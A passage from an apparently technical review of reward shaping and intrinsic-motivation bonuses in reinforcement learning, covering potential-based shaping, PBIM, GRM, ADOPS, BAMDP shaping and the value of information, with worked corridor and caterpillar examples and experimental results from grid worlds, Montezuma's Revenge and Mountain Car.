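If the best policy stays the same, the benefit has to come from faster learning. The ideal potential is the best task return that the agent can obtain from each state. In the corridor without discounting, this is 5 at the start, 6 one step closer to the goal, and 9 in the last cell before it. With the step cost included, the agent then receives

- −1 + 6 − 5 = 0 for moving right from the start
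- −1 + 5 − 5 = −1 for standing still
- −1 + 4 − 5 = −2 for moving left

The final move into the goal gives −1 + 10 − 9 = 0. The agent can now learn which action is best from the reward for a single step, even if the goal is 50 steps away. Without shaping, it receives no useful feedback until it first reaches the goal.

A designer who knew these returns would already have solved the task, so in practice, potentials are estimates. Ng, Harada and Russell tested the idea in a grid where moves succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. As Klassen explains, they estimated the number of steps to the goal as the distance divided by 0.8 and used the negative of this estimate as the potential. Agents with this potential learned faster.

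Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that two agents with tables of estimated returns make the same updates if one receives potential-based rewards and the other starts with the potentials already in its table. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the two agents also behave identically if their choices depend only on differences between the estimates. Shaping of this kind can therefore influence what an agent tries first, but its effect fades as experience replaces the initial estimates.

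A poor potential slows learning without changing the best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on this to use small, error-prone vision language models. They show the model two images from a simulated robot task and ask which is closer to the goal. They then train a network on the answers and use its output as the potential. Mistakes in the answers could teach the robot the wrong task if the answers were used as the reward itself, but in a potential they should only reduce the gain in speed. In two sets of simulated robot tasks, the method helped agents learn from less experience.

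They also keep every potential below 0.9, less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, as a precaution that the theorem does not require. Since the final state has a potential of zero, a potential of 1.5 just before the goal would make the total reward for the last move 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Reaching the goal would still be the best policy, but an agent that had not yet learned this would experience reaching it as a penalty.

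### Bonuses that depend on history

A first-visit bonus in the side room gives the agent 6 on its first entry, nothing on its second and no penalty for leaving. No fixed set of potentials can produce these rewards. Without discounting, shaping rewards from fixed potentials add up to zero around any loop, but a novelty bonus is never negative, so any loop that earns one has a positive total. Most other information rewards also don't fit the theorem, because they depend on the agent's history.

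One extension lets the potentials change over time. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policy survives if the reward for a move is

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where the first potential is the one in force when the agent arrives and the second is the one in force when it left. The same terms cancel as before. Bahrpeyma lists the conditions: the potentials must be bounded if the task continues forever, and the final potential must not depend on the agent's actions if it ends.

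The total shaping reward depends on when the program reads each potential. Suppose the room's potential falls from 6 to 3 while the agent is inside. The agent received 5.7 on entry. Its next step in the room gives 0.95 × 3 − 6 = −3.15, and leaving after that gives −3. With discounting, the total is 5.7 − 2.99 − 2.71 = 0. If the program used the new potential for both terms, the step in the room would give only −0.15, and the discounted total for the visit would be 2.85.

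Designers can also define potentials on what the agent knows instead of where it is. Both approaches still require a potential, whereas a curiosity bonus is a reward. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any ordinary reward into shaping with learned potentials. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reports that Behboudian and colleagues later found that the conversion protects the agent's first action in an episode but not the later ones. Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), which lowers the bonus weight to zero during training.

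### Taking the bonus back at the end

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a conversion called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). It gives the agent its usual bonus on every step except the last. On the last step, the agent pays everything back. If Fₖ is the bonus on step k and the episode lasts N steps, the final added reward is

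−(F₁/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₂/γᴺ⁻² + … + Fₙ₋₁/γ), with n = N

Dividing by powers of γ makes the later deduction larger than the bonus, which offsets discounting. At γ = 0.95, an agent that earns a bonus of 6 in the side room on step 2 and reaches the goal on step 9 loses 6/0.95⁷, or 8.59, at the goal. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonus and the deduction are both worth 5.7, so they cancel.

When an episode ends, the agent's past bonuses are deducted from its reward. The deduction grows over time at the same rate that discounting shrinks it, so its present value is the same whenever the episode ends. Any bonus the agent earns from now on will also be deducted in full. Its remaining choices therefore can't change the total discounted value of bonuses and deductions. They differ only in task reward and step penalties, so the best policy is unchanged.

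This argument requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does after earning it. Forbes and colleagues say that most information rewards, including RND, meet this condition, and name empowerment as the main exception. The episode must also end, because an agent that stood forever in a room with a repeated bonus would never lose the bonuses it had collected. With the 50-step limit from the earlier example, the agent that avoids the goal would lose its bonuses on step 50 and finish with a return of −50.

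A bonus that is later subtracted in full can help only until the agent learns about the subtraction. Forbes and colleagues intend this, and they subtract the bonus as late as possible so that the agent follows it at first and learns to disregard it later. The method therefore depends on the agent solving the task before it learns that exploring brings no net bonus, but still learning this before training ends.

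Subtracting the earlier bonuses at the end of an episode can also mislead the agent. Because bonuses are usually positive and the final adjustment is large and negative, the agent may at first learn that places it reaches late in an episode are bad. In an exploration task, these are often the places it most needs to visit. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus on every step, so that the average added reward is about zero on both ordinary steps and the final step. They call this normalised PBIM.

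In long episodes, the final penalty that cancels an early bonus can be very large. At γ = 0.99, a bonus earned 1,000 steps before the end is multiplied by 1/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 23,000, so a bonus of 0.01 leads to a final penalty of about 230. Discounted back to the step where the bonus was earned, that penalty is worth only 0.01, but a neural network that estimates returns has to learn from the full 230. Small differences in early bonuses then produce large differences in the final reward, which can mask the task reward.

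### Taking it back after a delay

The charge does not have to wait until the end. Forbes and colleagues generalise PBIM to a family of methods called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), in which the designer chooses when the agent repays each bonus:

new reward on step t = Fₜ − Σ mₜ,ᵢ Fᵢ/γᵗ⁻ⁱ, summed over steps i up to t

Here mₜ,ᵢ is the share of the bonus from step i that is subtracted from the reward on step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and none may be subtracted before the step on which the agent receives the bonus. Forbes and colleagues prove that any schedule that meets these conditions preserves the best policies, under the same assumption about later actions. They also prove that every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies can be written in this form.

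Their experiments cancel each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps and cancel any remaining bonuses on the last step. With a delay of zero, each bonus cancels at once, so the method is safe but has no effect. With a delay longer than the episode, the method is the same as PBIM. With a delay of one step and γ = 0.95, an agent visiting a side room that gives a bonus of 2 on every step gains 2 on entry, loses 2/0.95 − 2 = 0.11 on each further step in the room, and loses 2.11 on leaving. A potential of 2.11 in the room would give the same rewards.

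A short delay adds little to each repayment, only about 11% for ten steps at γ = 0.99. However, it also lets the agent learn sooner that the bonus has no net value.

Forbes and colleagues compared the methods on DoorKey-8×8, the grid world with the locked door, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. There was no penalty for each step, and an episode lasted at most 640 steps. The bonus for a position was α/n on the nth visit in an episode, with separate counts for visits with and without the key. The agents trained with PPO for 10 million steps.

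They also worked out when the bonus makes an agent linger. With γ = 0.995, waiting a step just before reaching the goal reduces the return by 0.005. With α = 0.025, the bonus for revisiting the same cell exceeds this loss until the fourth visit. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, waiting reduces the return by 0.01 and the bonus for a repeat visit is at most 0.0025, so waiting is never worthwhile. The table shows average episode lengths after training for both settings, and how long training took to converge in the first.

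| Added reward | Steps per episode, α = 0.005 | Steps per episode, α = 0.025 | Training steps to converge, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | Did not converge |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 634.7 | Did not converge |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, delay 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
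| GRM, delay 1 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 5.86 million |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

With the larger bonus, agents that received it unchanged reached the goal but took about 25 steps longer than necessary because they had learned to linger, as the calculation predicts. Without any bonus, agents in that setting never learned the task. GRM with a ten-step delay kept the benefit of the bonus and removed nearly all the lingering.

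PBIM had the same theoretical guarantee, but its normalised version took 51 steps and the other version failed completely. Both versions had the same best policy as GRM, so the difference lies in what the agents learned. Debts in these episodes could grow by a factor of at most about 25, far less than in a long video game.

The statistical tests in this experiment compare episodes from 16 parallel processes, not separate training runs. They show that the trained agents behaved differently, but not how reliably each method would produce such an agent again. For example, GRM with a one-step delay and no normalisation gave the shortest episodes with α = 0.025 but failed in the setting with α = 0.02.

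A second experiment tested whether the conversions protect an agent from a bonus it does not need. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, an agent without a bonus found the best route, which takes 13 steps, after about 500 episodes. Agents with a large RND bonus needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. Over ten runs, the agents without a bonus and both GRM versions with a one-step delay consistently ended up with the best route. The other agents took slightly longer routes on average. GRM with no normalisation and a ten-step delay, the delay that had worked best in DoorKey, did worst. A version of the grid 50 cells wide was meant to make a bonus necessary, but agents without one still did about as well as the best of the others.

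### Changing only the bonuses that mislead

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (ADOPS) changes a bonus only when that bonus would make a worse action look better or a better action look worse. It does not make every policy earn the same total bonus.

The agent keeps separate estimates for the task and for the bonus. Let V_E be the task return it expects from its current policy, and Q_E the task return it expects if it takes a particular action first and then follows that policy. V_I is the expected return from the bonus under the current policy, V_I(s′) is the same quantity for the next state, and F is the bonus for the action. ADOPS compares two numbers:

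value of the action = Q_E + F + γV_I(s′)

value of the current policy = V_E + V_I

If the action is worse for the task than the current policy, its combined value must be lower too, so ADOPS reduces the bonus, if necessary, until the action's combined value is lower by a small margin ε. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus, if necessary, until the combined values are equal.

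Suppose the agent in the corridor always heads for the goal, and there is no discounting. In the cell next to the side room, its expected task return is 10 − 6 = 4. If it entered the room first, its task return would be 10 − 8 = 2. A bonus of 6 for entering would raise the value of that action to 8, which is more than 4, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 2. A bonus of 1 would raise the value only to 3, so the agent may keep it in full.

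ADOPS never makes the agent give back a bonus, so there is no deduction that grows over time. It also lets different policies earn different total bonuses, which no potential-based method allows. Bahrpeyma notes that ADOPS does not require episodes to end or bonuses to be independent of later actions.

The guarantee has other conditions, the first of which is that the agent's value estimates are accurate. ADOPS decides whether to raise or reduce a bonus by comparing Q_E with V_E, so even a small error can reverse the decision. If the agent next to the side room wrongly estimated that entering would give a task return of 4.1, ADOPS would treat the detour as an improvement and leave the full bonus of 6 in place. Errors are most likely early in training, when the agent has seen little task reward and its estimates for different actions are nearly the same. A slight underestimate could then remove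 most of the bonus from an action that the agent needs to explore.

The second condition is that the learning algorithm settles only on stable policies, roughly those that further training would leave in place. This assumption is necessary because ADOPS ensures that a better action at least ties with the current policy, but a tie alone does not make the agent switch to it. The guarantee does not cover an algorithm that keeps alternating between policies.

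### The comparison on Montezuma's Revenge

The ADOPS paper compares ADOPS with the earlier conversions on Montezuma's Revenge. The game's episodes can be far longer than those in the grid worlds, which matters most for PBIM.

With γ = 0.99, cancelling a first-step bonus 4,500 steps later takes a penalty more than 10¹⁹ times as large. Even a bonus of one billionth would lead to a penalty of more than 40 billion.

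GRM avoids such numbers when the delay is short, but according to Bahrpeyma, the earlier potential-based conversions did no better than unshaped exploration in Montezuma's Revenge. One likely reason is that the agent soon learns that the bonus will be subtracted later. In DoorKey, the agent could find the goal before this mattered, but in Montezuma's Revenge it has to keep exploring for most of its training.

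According to Bahrpeyma, ADOPS did keep the benefit of the information reward in this game. An agent can learn to ignore bonuses that are later taken back, and ADOPS never takes them back, which may explain the result.

The comparison does not test whether ADOPS preserves the best policy. No agent is known to have played close to optimally, so the scores mainly reflect how well the agents explored. The small grid worlds test the guarantee better because their best route is known.

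### Guarantees in deep learning systems

The theorems describe which policies are best for a given reward, but according to Bahrpeyma's review of methods that adjust rewards during training, they do not describe how a neural network learns from a reward that keeps changing. The review covers only a selection of work, found by following citations, but in it Bahrpeyma identifies several points where ordinary training programs can break a guarantee or leave it with no practical effect.

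A program that reuses stored experience may train on a move and its reward long after storing them, when the potentials have changed. If the program updates the potential of the state where the agent arrived but keeps the old one for the state it left, the potential terms no longer cancel. If it recalculates both with the current potentials, as Müller and Kudenko do after each update, the stored rewards again have a form that preserves the best policy. The rewards still change slightly from one update to the next, and no theorem in the review shows how well an agent learns from such a sequence.

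When a potential depends on the agent's own network, stored experience or current policy, the state of the environment no longer determines the reward. The proof then applies to a larger process that includes the learner's state. Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee for this process does not imply one for the original task.

Programs also often rescale or clip rewards to stabilise training, and this can undo the cancellation. Suppose an agent without discounting climbs to a potential of 6 in six steps, earning 1 each time, and then drops back to 0 in a single step that should subtract 6. If the program limits every reward to between −1 and 1, the agent loses only 1 on the drop and can repeat the loop for a net gain of 5 each time, before any step penalties. Clipping PBIM's very large final deduction would keep it from disrupting training, but the agent would then keep most of its bonuses and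 the guarantee would no longer hold. Dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread, as RND does, has a similar effect if the estimate changes between the bonus and the matching deduction.

Some changes that make no difference in theory still affect learning. Bahrpeyma cites 2025 experiments in which adding the same constant to every potential improved the performance of deep reinforcement learning agents, although in the idealised setting this shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

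Even where a guarantee holds, it ensures only that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged, not that it speeds up learning. Bahrpeyma found only partial theoretical answers about learning speed, for particular methods and mostly for agents that store their estimates in tables.

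## Paying for information that helps the task

An agent that planned perfectly would need no bonus to explore. It would look into the side room whenever it expected the knowledge to raise its later task return by more than the trip would lower it, and otherwise it would walk past. Real agents cannot plan this well, and an information reward can partly compensate. The reward's size should depend on how much the information is worth for the task. Visit counts, prediction errors and bits do not measure that value.

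### Knowledge as part of the state

To plan its own learning, an agent has to treat what it knows as part of the state. A Bayes-adaptive MDP does this by combining the agent's physical state with the history of its observations. The model starts from a set of possible environments, each an ordinary MDP with a prior probability. After each observation the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and an action's expected reward is the average over the environments that remain possible.

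A policy for this larger MDP gives an action for every possible history, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected task return, including the reward the agent receives while it is still learning.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where every bite gives a reward of 21. Crawling to a neighbouring bush, or back, gives a reward of −5. There is a 10% chance that every bite of the bush gives 150, and otherwise the bush gives nothing. The caterpillar can only find out by biting the bush. The discount factor is 0.95.

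If the caterpillar stays on the weed, its return is 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420. If it tries the bush and finds food, it eats there forever, for a return of 3,000. If it finds nothing, it has wasted a bite and crawls back, which returns −5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420 = 374.3. Therefore

first bite at the bush: 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374.3 = 637

going to the bush: −5 + 0.95 × 637 = 600

The ideal caterpillar explores, even though the trip leaves it worse off nine times out of ten. The calculation includes no bonus for information, so the advantage of 180 comes entirely from food.

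The same calculation shows when exploring is a mistake. The caterpillar should stay on the weed if the chance of food is below about 2.8%, or if the chance is 10% but the discount factor is below about 0.815. It would then never find out if a neighbouring bush was rich in food. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a Bayes-optimal algorithm explores only when it expects to gain, so it does not always find the best policy for its actual environment.

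Adding an information reward to such a planner cannot raise its expected task return and may lower it. With a 1% chance of food, for example, exploring has an expected return of 375.5, which is 44.5 less than staying. A bonus above about 47 for the first bite would make the caterpillar go to the bush anyway.

### What the information is worth

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state in the Bayes-adaptive MDP into two parts. V\*(s, h) is the return the ideal planner expects in physical state s after history h, and h₀ is the initial history, before the planner has learned anything.

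value of opportunity = V\*(s, h₀)

value of information = V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)

The value of opportunity is what the agent's position is worth given only its initial beliefs. The value of information is the change in that worth due to what the agent has learned since.

On the weed, the caterpillar's value of opportunity is 600. If it learned for free that the bush had food, its expected return would rise to −5 + 0.95 × 3,000 = 2,845, so the value of information would be 2,245. If it learned that the bush was empty, its expected return would fall to 420, so the value of information would be −180. A negative value means only that the news was worse than the caterpillar had expected. On average, the free answer is worth 0.1 × 2,245 − 0.9 × 180 = 62.5. This average can never be negative for an ideal planner, because the planner could always ignore the answer.

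The amount of information in an answer is different from its value for the task. The answer about the bush provides 0.47 bits on average. If a good bush gave only 20 per bite, less than the weed, the answer would be worth nothing but would still provide 0.47 bits, so a reward for information gain would be the same. Such a reward guides the agent well where everything it can learn is useful, but distracts it where the environment has many irrelevant details.

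Other bonuses fail in similar ways. A bonus for prediction error stays high at a noisy television, although the information there has no value for the task. A bonus based on visit counts fades if the television has only a few channels, but not if it keeps showing new, useless ones.

Some added rewards stand in for the value of opportunity instead. A reward for getting closer to a visible goal gives the agent no information, but it corrects an agent that does not yet know that being near the goal is good. A penalty for surprise can keep a driverless car away from erratic drivers, but Lidayan and colleagues note that it would also make a driverless taxi avoid Times Square because the adverts there are unpredictable.

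Empowerment combines both kinds of signal. It favours trying different actions and discourages states where actions no longer have predictable effects. This explains why, in an earlier experiment, agents rewarded for empowerment barricaded themselves against flowing lava, even in a corner where they had little room to move.

### Agents that ignore what they will learn

In *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2015) note that finding the Bayes-optimal behaviour is intractable except in restricted cases. The planner has to consider every history that could follow from its actions, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Many common algorithms therefore plan as though their beliefs will not change, even though they update them after each observation.

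A caterpillar that plans this way compares fixed policies. Staying on the weed returns 420, moving to the bush for good returns 280, and crawling back and forth returns −100, so the caterpillar never leaves the weed. Even if it hatched on the bush, it would undervalue a bite there, because it assumes that it would crawl back to the weed even after finding food. It would value the bite at 0.1 × 150 + 0.95 × 394 = 389, where 394 is the return from crawling back. (The paper's appendix gives 369, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) The true value is 637, which is 248 higher.

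A bonus of 248 for the first bite would correct the mistake exactly, and any bonus above 58 would send this caterpillar to the bush. With a 1% chance of food, the plan leaves out only about 25 of task return. A bonus of that size would keep the caterpillar on the weed, which is the right decision, but a bonus of 100 would send it to the bush in both cases. A bonus is too large when it exceeds the task return that the agent's own planning leaves out, and the excess matters once it is large enough to change what the agent does.

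*Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2012) adds a bonus to the reward of an agent that averages over the environments it considers possible and plans in that average, as if it would learn nothing more. The bonus for an action is proportional to a standard deviation that measures how much the action's result differs between the possible environments. It shrinks as the agent becomes certain about its environment, however random that environment is. Unlike a bonus based on visit counts, it can also shrink for places the agent has never visited, if evidence from elsewhere shows what is there.

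Sorg and colleagues tested it in Hunt the Wumpus, a cave of 4 by 4 cells with hidden pits and a monster. The agent notices a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the monster. It has one arrow, earns 1 for killing the monster and loses 0.01 on all other steps. Each episode has a new cave, so the agent cannot learn from dying. All agents started with the correct probabilities for the pits and the monster, and they tuned the bonus weights for each method. The table gives averages over 500 episodes.

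| Method | Task return per episode |
|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 0.508 |
| Count bonus, 1/n | 0.293 |
| Count bonus, 1/√n | 0.291 |
| No bonus | 0.266 |
| Optimistic planning (BOSS) | 0.183 |

BOSS plans as though it could choose which of several possible caves is real, so it turns and shoots immediately, as if the monster were in its line of fire. The count bonuses worked best at a weight of 0.012, just above the step cost of 0.01. With much larger weights, the agent with the 1/√n bonus spent most of its time on safe actions that gave it no information, such as turning in circles. The variance bonus worked well over a wide range of weights but caused some off-task behaviour, with the agent occasionally locating a few more pits after it knew where the monster was.

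The variance bonus's advantage depends on whether the agent can learn about one action from evidence about another. In a simpler task where it could not, the variance bonus scored 3,465 and the 1/√n bonus 3,462, out of a possible 3,677.

### The optimal reward problem

The reward that makes a limited agent do best at a task may differ from the task reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis treat finding the best reward as a search problem. The designer fixes a learning agent, a distribution of environments, a set of possible reward functions and a separate score for the agent's whole life. Only this score represents the designer's goal. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected score when the agent learns from it.

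In an experiment by Barto and colleagues, a simple learning agent moved around a grid with two boxes. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and scored each one only by how many meals the agent ate. The best one gave 0.3 or 0.5 after a meal, −0.05 on most hungry steps, and −0.01 on hungry steps when a box had just been opened. The agent therefore kept opening the empty boxes, and had already learned to reach and open them when the food appeared. It ate more than an agent with the best reward function based on eating alone. Some other reward functions made the agent keep both boxes open even more often, but then it did not take the time to eat.

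Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead an agent planned. The agent moved in a grid with three corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared in another. An added reward favoured actions the agent had not taken recently in the same cell. This reward helped agents with limited foresight, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead would have. Agents that planned eight or more steps ahead could see every worm from anywhere, and for them no added reward improved on the task reward alone.

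Other experiments limited what the agent could observe or represent. The table shows worms eaten per step.

| Limit on the agent | Random actions | Task reward only | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the worm only on reaching it | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Cannot tell two dark cells apart | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Cannot model a wind that depends on the worm | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

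In the first row, the comparison agent keeps track of the places it has already searched. In the other two rows, the comparison agent is the best one that avoids the cells it cannot model. Worms kept reappearing out of sight, so the agent in the first row had to keep exploring forever, and a bonus that faded would have been wrong for it. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to neglected actions as to eating.

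In the dark cells and the wind, the best rewards penalised the agent for being where its model was often wrong, the opposite of a prediction-error bonus. The agent could never learn to predict those cells, so it did better by walking around them. An additional small count bonus encouraged it to gather enough data elsewhere for its model.

These results show what a well-chosen reward can achieve, but Sorg and colleagues had to search for each reward by simulating the agents in the same environments where they later tested them. The rewards did carry over between the last two environments. The one tuned for the dark cells scored 0.0782 in the wind, close to the 0.0806 of the reward tuned for the wind. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that instead uses the agent's experience to improve the reward during its life.

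### Information terms in active inference

Active inference, a theory of behaviour that began in neuroscience, includes an information reward in the agent's basic objective. The agent minimises expected free energy, which amounts to maximising the sum of two terms. The first is higher when the agent expects observations it prefers, and the second is the information it expects to gain about the environment's hidden state.

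Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, analyses how such an agent performs when only task reward counts. The standard agent evaluates a sequence of actions as though it would not update its beliefs along the way. It makes the same mistake as the caterpillar that stays on the weed, and the information term partly compensates for it.

Wei's main theorem gives upper limits on how far two agents fall short of the Bayes-optimal policy. Both plan without expecting to learn, but only one has the information term. Let R be the largest possible task reward per step, ε the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy, and C a limit on how much more often either agent visits any situation than the Bayes-optimal policy does. Without the information term, the part of the limit that comes from ignoring future observations is

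(C + 1)γRε/(1 − γ)²

The information term lowers this by (C + 1)ε/(1 − γ), a fraction (1 − γ)/(γR) of its value. At γ = 0.95 with a maximum reward of 1, that is only about 5%.

A lower limit on the worst case does not show that the agent actually does better. The theorem also assumes that the information term makes the agent no less similar to the Bayes-optimal policy, in a technical sense, and that preferences are strong enough for useful observations to outweigh the information reward they use up. It further assumes that every step offers an information gain of at least 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. The caterpillar can learn only 0.47 bits in its whole life, so the theorem does not apply to it. Wei calls the assumptions about the agents' behaviour conservative and points out that in many tasks the value of information soon falls to zero, which leaves little difference between the agents.

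A newer version of active inference accounts for future belief updates when planning. Its task term alone would then lead to Bayes-optimal behaviour, so the information term no longer corrects anything. Wei warns that the information term may distract the agent unless the designer gives the task reward enough weight.

### Potentials on what the agent has learned

A designer who cannot calculate the value of information could still reward the agent for knowledge in a form that limits the damage. Lidayan and colleagues do this by defining a potential φ on the agent's whole history h instead of its current state. The added reward on step t is

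F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

The potential might be the number of different places the agent has visited, or its certainty about how the environment works. If γ = 1 and the potential is minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs, the result is exactly the information-gain reward.

Their first theorem extends the 1999 result on potential-based shaping. An added reward keeps Bayes-optimal learning algorithms optimal in every Bayes-adaptive MDP if and only if it has this potential-based form. The theorem requires that the added reward not enter the history as evidence about the environment, and that the return cover the agent's whole life.

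Suppose the caterpillar gains a potential of 40 once it has tasted the bush. It receives 0.95 × 40 = 38 with the first bite and loses 40 − 38 = 2 on every later step, even though it keeps its knowledge. After discounting, these losses add up to 38, cancelling the initial reward.

Kim and colleagues had earlier used potentials on the agent's state and beliefs to guide a planner that searches through possible futures. One of their potentials averages the best returns in several environments sampled from the current beliefs. They also found that if the designer subtracts the potential from both the upper and lower estimates with which the search starts, the search examines exactly the same futures as it would without the potential. According to Lidayan and colleagues, Kim's group did not prove that the shaping theorem still holds in this setting.

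An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm does not maximise return over its whole life. It looks for a policy with a high return per episode. In an episode of N steps that starts at step t of training, the potential terms cancel except for

γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ) − φ(hₜ), with n = N

The last term is the same for every policy, but the first depends on what the agent learns during the episode. The second theorem therefore needs more conditions. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, then for any margin, however small, there is a time after which the best policy for the combined reward comes within that margin of the highest task return. By then the potential has almost stopped rising, so no policy can gain much from it.

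The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, and the proof applies only to an agent that follows a best policy. If an agent always ignores the side room, its potential stays constant, even though a visit would still raise it.

Episodes must also have equal lengths. At γ = 0.95, a constant potential of 6 adds 4.64 − 6 = −1.36 to the return of a 5-step episode but 0.46 − 6 = −5.54 to that of a 50-step episode. The agent then has a reason to finish early, even by failing, as it does with a per-step penalty. Lidayan and colleagues correct this by adding to the last step all the potential-based rewards that would have followed had the episode run to its full length.

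### Slot machines, levers and a car in a valley

The first experiment tested the theorem about learning algorithms. An outer algorithm trained a neural network to play two-armed slot machines in which one arm, chosen at random, paid out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The network had ten pulls on each machine to find and use the better arm. At first it switched between arms too much, so Lidayan and colleagues used the number of pulls of the first arm that had paid out as a potential. Over ten training runs, the network played better sooner, and its final strategy was still optimal.

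When the network received the same number directly as a reward, it learned to stay with the first winning arm whatever happened next. If the first pull wins, there is a 10% chance that arm is the worse one, and each further pull of it then lowers expected reward by 0.8. The network never reached the best possible performance.

The second experiment had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 on every pull. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far. In 32 runs per setting, agents with this potential tried more levers on average than agents with no added reward, and they ended up pulling the right lever every time. A third group, whose added reward was ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls, kept switching between the right lever and others.

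The size of the entropy bonus explains this. With natural logarithms, one wrong pull among ten raises the bonus by 3.25 per step for ten steps. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, this adds up to about 21, more than the 10 lost through the wrong pull. With a weight of 4 instead of 10, the extra bonus would be about 8.5, too little to make up for that single wrong pull. The comparison therefore shows that a large entropy bonus can do harm, but a smaller one might have been harmless.

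The third experiment used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Each step gives −1, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained agents with PPO, ten runs per setting, and compared three uses of the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

- As a direct reward, with a weight of 4, it taught the car to climb early in training, but the agents eventually avoided the goal. At any distance above 0.25, the car earned more than the step cost took away, and reaching the goal would have ended this income.
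- As an ordinary potential on the car's position, it did no harm but did not speed up learning. One possible reason is that the car loses the reward again whenever it rolls back, which it has to do to build up speed.
- As a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed to reduce the effect of lucky runs, it helped the agents learn to reach the goal sooner, and they did not avoid it.

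The greatest distance so far never decreases and is bounded by the width of the valley, so it meets the conditions of the second theorem. It also happens to be a good guide in this task, because a car that has learned to climb further has learned most of what it needs. All three tasks are small, and in each the designers knew in advance what would be useful to learn. The theorems limit the lasting harm from a badly chosen potential, but they do not help a designer find a good one.

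### Curiosity that resists the television

A prediction-error reward that uses the error itself as a potential does not meet the conditions of the second theorem, because the error rises whenever the agent turns to the noisy television and falls when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues instead split curiosity into two parts.

One part is an ordinary potential on the current state, equal to the prediction error of a fixed model. It encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar states but gives it no reason to stay in them. The other part is a potential on the history, equal to the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of test moves. Watching random pictures on the television cannot keep raising this accuracy, so the agent soon gets no reward for watching them.

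The test used a row of eight states, with the start at one end and a reward of 1 at the other. A "watch TV" action near the start moved the agent at random between two neighbouring states. The original curiosity reward was η/2 times the prediction error. With η = 4, watching gave an average reward of 1 per step, the same as reaching the goal, and the agent could get it much sooner. Agents with η of 4 or more reliably learned to watch television and collected almost no task reward. With the converted reward, agents found the goal faster than agents with no added reward and did not get stuck. Each part also helped on its own.

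The experiment fairly tests whether the television still traps the agent, but it is a weaker test of whether the new reward is good at exploration, because the potential pointed towards the goal. The designers set the fixed model's error by hand to 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the four states furthest away.

In a longer task, the agent would exhaust the reward for improving its model. Lidayan and colleagues suggest periodically refreshing the fixed model and the test moves. The fixed model must stay the same within each episode, and each set of test moves must last long enough for the accuracy to level off. Each refresh makes more reward available, so the total has no limit if the designer keeps refreshing indefinitely.

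### Whether the agent should pay the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues take back each bonus by the end of the episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that this is inappropriate for a reward that measures the value of information, because what the agent learned in one episode can still be useful in the next. In their own method, the potential stays at its new level, so the agent keeps the reward for what it learned.

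Letting the agent keep the reward can lower its task return. Suppose the agent in the corridor gains a potential of 6 the first time it ever looks into the side room, and there is no discounting. In that episode the best policy is to make the detour, as with the earlier one-time bonus of 6, and the task return falls from 5 to 1. In later episodes the potential is 6 whatever the agent does, so the direct route is best again. If the agent had to repay the potential at the goal, the detour would give only 1 even in the first episode, and the agent would have no reason to make it.

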